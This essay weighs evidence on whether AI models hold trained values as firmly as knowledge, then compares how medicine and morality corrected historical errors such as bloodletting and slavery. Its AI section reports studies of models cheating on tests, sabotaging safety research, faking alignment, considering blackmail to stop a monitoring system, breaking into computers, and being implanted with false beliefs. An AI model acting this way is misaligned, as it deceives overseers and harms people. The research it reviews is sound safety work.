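A company that has to pay for what its AI leaves out has a reason to train a more candid AI, but the training helps only if it lasts. Suppose the footbridge AI learns that road salt corrodes anchor bolts and that a safety report should mention known flaws. If it still accounts for corrosion in each new job but no longer mentions flaws, training has corrected its beliefs more firmly than its values.

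### What a fair comparison needs

To compare how firmly a model holds values and knowledge, developers would have to teach it a new fact and a new rule of conduct, with similar amounts of training for each. They would then test whether the model applies each lesson in new settings. If the fact were a corrosion figure and the rule were to disclose flaws, they could check whether the model uses the figure when it designs a car park and discloses a flaw when it writes about a medical device. They would also train the model on equal numbers of examples contradicting the fact and the rule, and measure how much of each lesson remains.

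The share of the original gain that the model keeps is a fairer measure than raw scores, which could mislead because the model may start out better at one task than the other. If correct use of the fact rises from 10% to 90% and later falls to 70%, the model keeps 60 of the 80 points it gained, or 75%. If its rate of disclosure rises from 40% to 80% and later falls to 60%, it keeps 20 of the 40 points, or 50%.

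Defenders of the asymmetry need to show results like these for many facts and many values, and to show that the gap doesn't close as models become more capable. Their opponents need to show that facts and values survive about equally well, including when the model could gain by breaking the rule and sees no sign that anyone is checking.

The test of the rule has to measure what the model does, since a model can know what people value without acting on it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes break-ins by the company's models during cybersecurity tests partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Those models could presumably have explained why breaking into a company's computers is wrong.

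Researchers don't seem to have published a comparison that meets all these conditions, but they have tested parts of it.

### Narrow training that spoiled conduct in general

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without disclosing the flaws. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, as Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs*. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

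This misalignment takes little training to produce. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that later studies found it in models with only half a billion weights, and after updates that added little more than the product of two lists of numbers to a model. For a weight matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, such an update means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial data raised the share of its answers that counted as misaligned from zero to 40.7%.

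*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* describes a study in which training a model on examples of one bad habit led to general misconduct unless researchers penalised changes to the rest of its behaviour. For the same size of change to the weights, general misconduct fitted the training examples better than the bad habit alone. If the same applied to the footbridge AI, a few rewards for evasive paragraphs about bolts might make it evasive about everything, because that is the simpler change.

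The damage is uneven, though. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that they could partly predict a model's scores on particular questions from its internal state before the narrow training. So the outcome depends on what the model had already learned as well as on the bad examples.

Developers can cause the same problem without choosing any bad examples. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained on real coding tasks learned to cheat on the tests, and at about the same time began to sabotage safety research and pretend to be aligned. The researchers had first given it documents about ways to cheat, so it didn't have to discover them itself.

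Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt hinted at how to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended up cheating almost every time. It also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, including one where it could blackmail someone to stop the launch of a monitoring system and another where it could invent a colleague's legal violation to gain influence. Its behavior in these scenarios did not worsen in the runs where it never learned to cheat.

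When Jose and Stastny added a sentence to the training prompt saying that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case, the model still learned to cheat, but its conduct elsewhere stayed close to that of models that had never cheated. This technique is called inoculation prompting. The result suggests that the model's wider conduct depended on what the cheating implied about the sort of AI it was, and not on the reward alone. Golechha and colleagues, however, found no measurable benefit from the technique in the models they tested.

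These experiments are good evidence that a small amount of training can undo a model's good conduct. They fit less well with Rob Bensinger's view that skills help an AI learn other skills, whereas caring about something doesn't spread in the same way. Models trained to be dishonest about code also became dishonest about other things, which suggests that good conduct might spread too.

### Good conduct that spread

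Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write realistic conversations in which these traits were hard to show. In one conversation, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes, and the safest answer is to avoid updating the whole fleet. Each conversation came with criteria for a good reply, and the model being trained was rewarded for meeting them.

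The researchers made these conversations 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data and compared it with a model trained for the same amount on the usual data alone. The model trained with the conversations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that others had built independently, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and so were three declines.

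A more demanding version trained a model only on conversations about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health and declined significantly on one. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Conversely, a model trained without any health or science conversations improved on health evaluations.

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested several other explanations, including that the conversations helped simply by exposing the model to difficult situations. They trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. It showed no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for good conduct improved significantly on seven. The improvement therefore depended on what was rewarded, not just on the subject matter.

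The improved model also refused more often than the ordinary model, 23.9% of the time compared with 13.2% on the alignment evaluations, and 2.7% compared with 1.5% in everyday conversations. But when the researchers compared only the cases where neither model refused, the improved model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

The model may also have become better at recognising tests, which is harder to rule out. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used material from real conversations with OpenAI's products, which should look less like a test. The model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain across all 16 was only 3.6 points. The overall average gain was 9.1 points, so the average on the other 37 must have been about 11.5. Test recognition may explain some of that difference, though the two groups also measured different things.

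The researchers then tried to undo the training by fine-tuning the model on inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. They did the same to a model from before the reinforcement learning stage.

| Evaluation | Fall in score, model before reinforcement learning | Fall in score, model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 35 points | 31 points |
| HealthBench Professional | 30 points | 21 points |
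| General misalignment | 36 points | 8 points |
| Questions about the model's goals and conduct | 46 points | 7 points |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 27 points | 16 points |

The trained model learned to give bad medical advice almost as readily, but the damage spread much less. In the right-hand column, general conduct held up better than medical answers did, the opposite of what the asymmetry predicts. But this comparison isn't fair, because the bad advice attacked the medical answers directly and general conduct only indirectly. Also, only one of the two models had been through reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that a lot of reinforcement learning of any kind might have made the model's conduct harder to change.

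Even so, this is the best evidence that trained values can both spread and last, and it weakens Bensinger's argument that good values must come piece by piece. It doesn't solve the problem of unreliable rewards, because a consistent error in the criteria could spread in the same way. If the criteria gave too much credit for polish in answers about health, the model might learn to value polish in bridge reports too.

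### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Developers might give models better values by starting earlier in training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied the text about AI in the training data. For one model, about 1% of the text consisted of artificial news articles, stories and papers in which AIs behaved well in high-stakes situations, while for another, the AIs behaved badly.

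The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions, each with two possible actions. In one, the model chose whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. An ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 51% for the model that had read about badly behaved AIs and 9% for the one that had read about well-behaved AIs. On questions with no matching documents in the training text, reading about well-behaved AIs still cut the rate from 40% to 6%, while reading about badly behaved AIs had no effect.

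The effect persisted through later training on conversations and preferences. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good stories chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on the bad stories also did better than the ordinary model after this later training.

It isn't clear how well these answers measure a model's values. Tice and colleagues describe the test as measuring a model's predictions of how an AI assistant will behave. A model that has read thousands of stories about honest AIs may have learned a fact about fictional AIs, and it can pick the matching answer without having to behave honestly itself.

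OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to get the same benefit in a stronger model under more realistic conditions. In March 2026, researchers took a model similar to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, after pre-training. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar problems, with no safety training.

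On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On most conversational tests, the models trained on good and bad stories had similar results, and both did as well as or better than the model trained on no stories. On one of these tests, the model trained on bad stories behaved better than the one trained on good stories. On tasks where the models had to act, such as coding problems that gave them an opportunity to cheat, all three had about the same average score.

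This is a clear example of trained conduct that failed to spread, but it doesn't show that values are weaker than knowledge. The researchers tried only one kind of fictional document and may have used too few of them. They also didn't report testing how well the model retained facts from the same documents. If it had lost those just as thoroughly, the result would support neither side.

The experiment also produced some evidence against the pessimists. Scores on all but one of the conversation tests improved as the models trained on mathematics and code, although the training did not reward good conduct. Better reasoning may have helped the models identify what the questions were testing, so the higher scores don't necessarily reflect better values.

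OpenAI's two studies may have come out differently because Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded a model for its own actions, while the documents in the other study only described what other AIs had done. Explaining the reasons for good conduct may also help. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite *Teaching Claude Why*, a 2026 study by Kutasov and colleagues, in which documents giving those reasons worked better in new situations than examples of the conduct alone. Some of the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

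### False facts also stick

Developers can use artificial documents to teach a model factual claims as well as values, including false claims. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B. For each one, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 documents written as if the claim were true, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text.

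One claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. After training on it, the model used 450°F when it wrote oven software and took the higher temperature into account when it estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. When the researchers told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, its belief weakened only slightly. It also kept the belief through four rounds of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Giving a reasoning model more time to think made no consistent difference.

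If false facts can spread and resist challenge this well, a belief's firmness isn't evidence that it has been tested against reality. If a baker burns a cake by following a model's false advice, the failure doesn't retrain the model. This weakens the contrast between beliefs and values, at least for those stored in a model's weights.

The model's other knowledge did offer some protection. Slocum and colleagues found that claims contradicting basic science were much more fragile. After they taught the model that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, it used the wrong law in physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. This fits Yudkowsky's point that true beliefs support one another because they describe the same world.

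Jose and Stastny found something similar with a claim that is partly about values. They trained the same Llama model on about 56,000 documents saying that cheating on tests is compatible with good behaviour because it shows developers where their tests are weak. The model passed tests of belief adapted from Slocum and colleagues. It defended the claim in debate and described its own cheating more favourably.

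The researchers hoped that this belief would protect the model as inoculation prompting had, but after learning to cheat, the model was more misaligned than models that had never read the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A model can therefore express a belief consistently without the belief shaping what it learns next.

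Another set of documents worked as intended. It described AIs that cheat as favouring results over rules in ethical questions, in terms that people who judge acts by their consequences might use for themselves. Llama had not strongly associated cheating with this view beforehand. After reading the documents and learning to cheat, it gave more answers that appealed to consequences. Learning to cheat without the documents had no such effect.

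Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than they can override an old one, in this case the link between cheating and being a bad AI. They tested only one model and one training environment, with far less text than pre-training uses. But as in the gravity result, a new lesson was harder to teach when it contradicted what the model had already learned. This suggests that how firmly a model holds a lesson depends more on earlier training than on whether the lesson is about facts or values.

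### What later training wears away

Further training can also make a model lose knowledge. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on facts new to it can make it lose facts it already knew. In a small test in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model knew the catalogue numbers of 43 biological terms before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, it was about 90% less likely to lose a term's number if the term appeared in the training data.

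*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that what a model remembered depended more on how researchers taught later facts than on how they had taught the original ones. If values behave similarly, a model that stops disclosing flaws after a year of other training may only have lacked practice. To compare values with knowledge fairly, researchers would need to check whether the model had forgotten unpractised facts at the same rate.

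Models can also seem to have forgotten more than they have. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on an artificial language, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its grammar rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules, but when given text that used those rules, they could still interpret it well enough to predict what came next. They lost that ability only after many times more training. A model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one showed the same pattern.

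The two processes also responded differently to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Suppressing a behaviour took time proportional to 1/(learning rate), while erasing what supported it took time proportional to 1/(learning rate)². Halving the learning rate would therefore double the time needed to suppress the behaviour but quadruple the time needed to erase its support. Developers who fine-tune with a low learning rate may be especially likely to stop a behaviour without removing what supports it.

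Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to make a weapon. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that much of the information may still be recoverable after a model seems to have forgotten it.

The same may be true of good conduct. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, the model trained on risky financial data scored 46.2% on a test of honesty, down from 56.3%. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity linked to honesty in the original model and added it to the damaged one. Its honesty score rose to between 74.6% and 79.4%, depending on the method, and its rate of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%. The bad training had evidently not removed the model's ability to be honest. Safety training may also leave bad tendencies in place.

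### Safety that depends on limited ability

Anthropic has had to judge how far it can rely on its own models' values. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models covered are unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways nobody has noticed. The report also argues that they are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, which would limit the harm if the first claim were wrong.

The evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models' misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They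 did not have the level of access that Anthropic later described for independent evaluators. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but did neither.

This judgment means that informed outsiders would not yet rely on the models' values if the models could do much more harm. It is a judgment about the evidence, and it doesn't show that those values were bad or easily lost. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. If limited ability is the main reason the risk is low, developers will need much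 better evidence about their models' values as that ability grows.

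## How science and morality have corrected their errors

Human societies have been making factual and moral mistakes for much longer than AI systems have. If reality corrects false beliefs more reliably than people correct bad values, factual errors should disappear faster than moral ones, in more places, and return less often. Learned people defended both bloodletting and slavery for more than two thousand years, and both practices lost most of their support in the nineteenth century. These two cases can't settle a general claim, especially since almost everyone now condemns both, but historians know a good deal about how each ended.

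### Two thousand years of bleeding

Hippocrates recommended bleeding for most diseases, and Galen and Avicenna also supported it. *Once upon a time, inflammation* describes how the sixteenth-century surgeon Ambroise Paré bled a young man 27 times in four days and told the story to encourage timid colleagues. Guy Patin, a seventeenth-century dean of the Paris medical school, bled his wife 12 times for pleurisy and his son 20 times for a fever, presumably to save their lives. Doctors like Patin saw their patients die or recover, but they couldn't easily tell whether bleeding helped, because many patients would have recovered anyway and hardly anyone compared one group with another.

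In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis published a comparison of pneumonia patients treated by bleeding. *Spirit of the Foreign Periodicals*, a notice from the time, reports 78 patients, of whom 28 died. Louis had bled all of them at least once, so he compared early bleeding with late. According to *An Essay on Clinical Instruction*, 18 of the 41 patients first bled within four days of falling ill died (44%), compared with 9 of the 36 first bled later (25%). Louis called the result "frightful". He argued that differences in age and severity didn't explain it, and concluded that bleeding had very little effect on the course of pneumonia.

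His evidence was weaker than it looks. Patients first bled on the fifth day had already survived the first four, while the early group included those who died soonest. And with groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

Better evidence came from a Vienna hospital that stopped bleeding pneumonia patients in 1844. *Of Bloodletting in Pneumonia*, published in 1853, summarises figures from Dietl, a physician there. Of 750 patients treated without bleeding, 69 (9%) died, whereas Louis had lost 36%. The two sets of patients may have differed, but anyone who thought bleeding saved lives now had to explain why so many people recovered without it.

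Some doctors continued to defend bloodletting. One, in the *Abstract of the Proceedings of the Buffalo Medical Association*, accepted that recoveries don't show whether a treatment works if patients tend to recover without it. But he denied that anyone had shown that patients tend to recover without treatment from the kind of pneumonia he treated by bleeding.

In Sweden, provincial doctors commonly used leeches until the early 1860s, and one doctor paid a midwife to bleed patients as late as 1895. *The Open Body Closed* finds that Swedish doctors never openly weighed the strengths and weaknesses of bleeding before giving it up. They came to associate it with quacks and peasants, so bleeding patients put a doctor's reputation at risk. This social sanction helped end a false belief that had persisted through two thousand years of patients' deaths, though counts like Louis's may also have contributed.

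### A faster correction

For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on stress and excess acid. Drugs that reduced acid healed ulcers, which seemed to support the theory, but the ulcers often came back when patients stopped treatment. In the early 1980s two Australian doctors, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, linked ulcers to a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*. Many specialists doubted them, and in 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium and developed an inflamed stomach. In later trials, antibiotics stopped most ulcers from returning. In 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

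This correction took about twelve years. Galen's patients also either responded to treatment or didn't, but Marshall's generation could grow bacteria in a laboratory and randomly assign patients to treatments. Reality corrected the belief quickly once doctors could connect a failed treatment with its cause.

### Published results that don't repeat

Modern methods still leave many errors in print. For *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the average effect in the repeats was half as large.

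*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) tested claims from 164 papers in fields including economics, education and psychology. By the most common standard, 49% of the papers replicated. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, which means the share of variation explained (the square of the correlation) fell from about 6% to 1%. Laboratory biology may do no better. In *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, between 15% and 45% of 47 experiments replicated, depending on the criterion.

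A failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false. The two studies may have differed in a way that mattered, and effects normally shrink somewhat when researchers repeat only positive results. But many of the claims that failed had stood for years before anyone tested them again. Probably few people had made plans that would visibly fail if the claims were wrong.

People can often tell which claims are doubtful. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that two groups of human forecasters correctly predicted whether a result would replicate 76% and 78% of the time. These doubts alone did not correct the published record because, as the Open Science Collaboration points out, individual scientists gain more from new findings than from checking old ones.

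Deference to leading scientists may also slow correction. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied fields in which an eminent life scientist had died prematurely. The scientist's collaborators then published less in the field, while outsiders published markedly more. In a 2015 version covering 452 such scientists, the outsiders' increase averaged 8.6%. Their papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a living leader. Citations measure influence rather than truth, so the leaders were not necessarily wrong.

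Experts in mathematics can also share a mistaken expectation. Many expected the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices, to be 2. But Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that in November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is 9/4.

### Slavery as an experiment

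Elizabeth Anderson thinks societies can test moral rules much as scientists test theories. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a Prindle Institute podcast interview, she describes "experiments in living", in which people live under a set of rules and find out whether everyone affected can accept them.

Defenders of American slavery claimed that enslaved people were happier than the "wage slaves" of the North. Anderson replies that enslaved people continually escaped north, while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. Enslaved people who couldn't escape broke tools, left plantations without a pass, or killed and ate the owner's pigs. She counts each of these acts as a refusal to accept the rules.

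Escapes by enslaved people are strong evidence against the claim that they wanted to remain enslaved, and nobody needs modern values to see that. But an owner who already knew they wanted to be free and didn't care had no false belief for the escapes to correct.

Anderson accepts that argument alone rarely moves the powerful, because they judge in their own favour without noticing. Her example is the French philosopher Condorcet, who wanted equal rights for women immediately but thought most enslaved people should wait decades for their freedom. He knew slavery violated their rights, yet he worried about slaveholders' fortunes. Medical researchers reduce wishful thinking by hiding who has received the real drug. Anderson thinks organised resistance does a similar job in morality, because it forces powerful people to notice that others reject the rules. She adds that they can ignore criticism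 if life goes on as usual, so on her account moral correction also depends heavily on sanctions such as strikes, boycotts and other disruption.

Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after slavery as experiments in free labour. Freed people disputed the terms on which they were supposed to work, and so won more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given them on the basis of moral argument alone. They also partly corrected racist beliefs about black people.

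These experiments had no agreed measure of success, whereas everyone, including Patin, could agree that his patients had died. The historian Allen Guelzo, discussing Seymour Drescher's work, notes that the early results from Haiti and Sierra Leone were discouraging, and that statistics seemed to favour slave labour for certain crops and climates. Many planters judged emancipation by sugar production, which fell when many freed people chose to grow food on their own land. Growing their own food was part of what they wanted freedom for, so they had reason to welcome a change that planters counted as a failure.

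### Profit, power and timing

Moral learning may have had little to do with abolition. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery when the Caribbean sugar economy declined and industrial capitalism no longer needed slave labor. Drescher countered that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament abolished it in 1807. According to Guelzo, Drescher sees the decision to free the slaves despite the economic evidence as the best proof that ideology mattered more than profit.

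Abolition could also have resulted from economic interests and moral views together. British manufacturing was growing, and people who made their living from it had little to lose from abolition. They could have campaigned against slavery for a long time out of sincere moral conviction and succeeded only when they gained political influence.

The timing of the British campaign against the slave trade, which began in the late 1780s, also seems partly accidental. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown traces the campaign to circumstances created by the American Revolution and its aftermath. Without them, it might have started much later.

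The Civil War ended slavery in the United States by forcing the defeated states to free four million people, but those states went on to impose racial segregation, which lasted until the 1960s. Being forced to give up slavery did not lead many former slaveholders or their successors to adopt the values that abolitionists hoped for.

Science does not look much faster than morality at correcting its errors in the nineteenth century. Britain took about 46 years to go from an organised campaign in 1787 to an 1833 law ending slavery in most of its colonies. In Sweden, doctors commonly used leeches for about 25 years after Louis published his counts, and some used them for longer. Medicine looks much faster in the later case of ulcers, after its methods had improved.

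Some moral and scientific corrections have also been reversed. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, restored it in 1802 and abolished it again in 1848. The British navy largely eliminated scurvy after it began issuing lemon juice in 1795. In the 1860s it switched to lime juice with much less vitamin C, and by the early twentieth century some doctors on polar expeditions blamed scurvy on tainted meat. Sailors who lacked vitamin C still fell ill, which eventually led researchers back to the cause. Restoring slavery did the slaveholders no comparable harm until people resisted.

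### Whether moral views are converging

If people everywhere were discovering the same moral truths, their values should become more alike. The World Values Survey has asked some of the same questions since 1981. Across 76 countries, answers to 27 of 40 questions about values had moved further apart by 2022. Answers diverged most on questions about tolerance and self-expression, mainly because rich Western countries moved away from the rest.

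The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% in the country's first survey to 18% in its latest, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32% to 49%. But neighbouring countries have become more alike. Most of the worldwide divergence had happened by the fifth of the survey's seven rounds.

The public in different countries disagrees about well-established science, such as evolution, as well as about values. Engineers in Australia and Pakistan use the same figures for the strength of steel, but they are specialists, so their agreement is not a fair comparison with the public's moral disagreement. Moral views have also moved in a common direction on some matters. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* draws on a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. A moral correction can spread across the world, at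 least in law. No country's law now recognises the ownership of one person by another, though illegal forced labour continues.

### The odds of an undiscovered wrong

Evan Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that modern Western societies are probably committing some grave wrong without knowing it. Nearly every earlier society did. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people. It would be surprising if the present generation were the first to avoid such errors.

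His other argument is about probability. Suppose someone is 95% confident that each of fifteen practices, such as the present treatment of prisoners or farm animals, is not a moral catastrophe. If the fifteen judgments are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

so there is a 54% chance that at least one is wrong. The figure depends on how the possible errors are related. If all fifteen judgments would fail together, because they rest on one shared assumption, the chance of a catastrophe is only 5%. If no two could be wrong at once, it is 75%. Williams points out that some errors do exclude each other, since a society can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. He also thinks that a full list would have far more than fifteen items.

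Williams assumes that moral claims can be objectively true. His conclusion doesn't establish that science corrects its errors more reliably than morality does, because scientists have also discarded most of their old theories, and a similar argument suggests that some current ones are false. The comparison would need evidence that science is better at finding its remaining errors. Williams thinks that finding moral errors takes deliberate effort, and recommends that societies treat intellectual progress as urgent and save resources so that they can change course quickly.

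### Agreement with ourselves

All these comparisons judge the past by present standards. Historians call bloodletting for pneumonia an error because modern medicine rejects it, and they call slavery wrong because modern morality condemns it. Apparent progress might therefore show only that recent people agree with us more than earlier people did.

Pure drift could produce such a record. Suppose a society's view on some moral question moves one step left or right at random in each generation. After n generations, it is typically √n steps from where it began. The view of sixteen generations ago is therefore typically four steps from the present one, that of four generations ago two steps, and that of the last generation one step. People looking back would see their ancestors' views steadily approaching the present one, although nothing guided the change. Their descendants would see the same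 pattern leading to a different view.

The objection applies to science too, but scientists can partly answer it. A doctor in 1650 and a doctor today would disagree about what causes disease, but they could agree on whether a patient has died. Dietl's figures would have troubled Patin by Patin's own standards. An astronomer can predict when an eclipse will happen, and people who reject the astronomer's theory will still see the sky darken. Antibiotics can cure an ulcer even if the patient is sure that stress caused it. If medical beliefs had merely drifted, there would be no reason for treatments to get better at keeping people alive.

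This answer has limits. A theory can predict well and still be false. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, predicted the positions of the planets fairly well but placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. Many of the findings that failed to replicate also had no working technology behind them, so their main support was the agreement of other researchers.

Morality has no equally independent check, as Quine complained. The closest it has is the choice between two social arrangements made by people who have lived under both. When a French army threatened to restore slavery in Haiti in 1802, people who had known both slavery and freedom fought it, and they won independence in 1804. Their choice doesn't depend on what anyone believes today. But American slaveholders had also lived under both arrangements, and many wanted slavery back. Someone has to decide whose choice counts. A simple majority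 wouldn't be a reliable test, because enslaved people made up only about a third of the population of the American slave states in 1860.

Drawing on Dewey, the philosopher Philip Kitcher offers a fuller test in *Moral Progress* (2021). He thinks of moral progress as solving problems rather than approaching a final truth. A problem comes to light when people complain about how others treat them. To judge the complaint, Kitcher asks what would happen in an ideal conversation that included everyone affected. The participants would use the best available information, try to understand one another, and look for an outcome that all could live with. Real societies can only approximate this, but he wants them to build institutions that look for complaints instead of waiting until people are desperate enough to revolt.

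Under Kitcher's conditions for an ideal conversation, slaveholders could not have relied on false claims about contented slaves, and enslaved people would have been there to contradict them. The test could also condemn practices that most people now accept, so it does more than confirm current opinion. But nobody can hold the ideal conversation, and people who predict its outcome may only be predicting their own opinion. The conditions also require each participant to take everyone else's interests seriously, which a committed slaveholder refused to do. He would lose nothing he cared about by staying out of the conversation unless other people made him, whereas a doctor who refused to look at Dietl's figures would go on losing patients he wanted to save.
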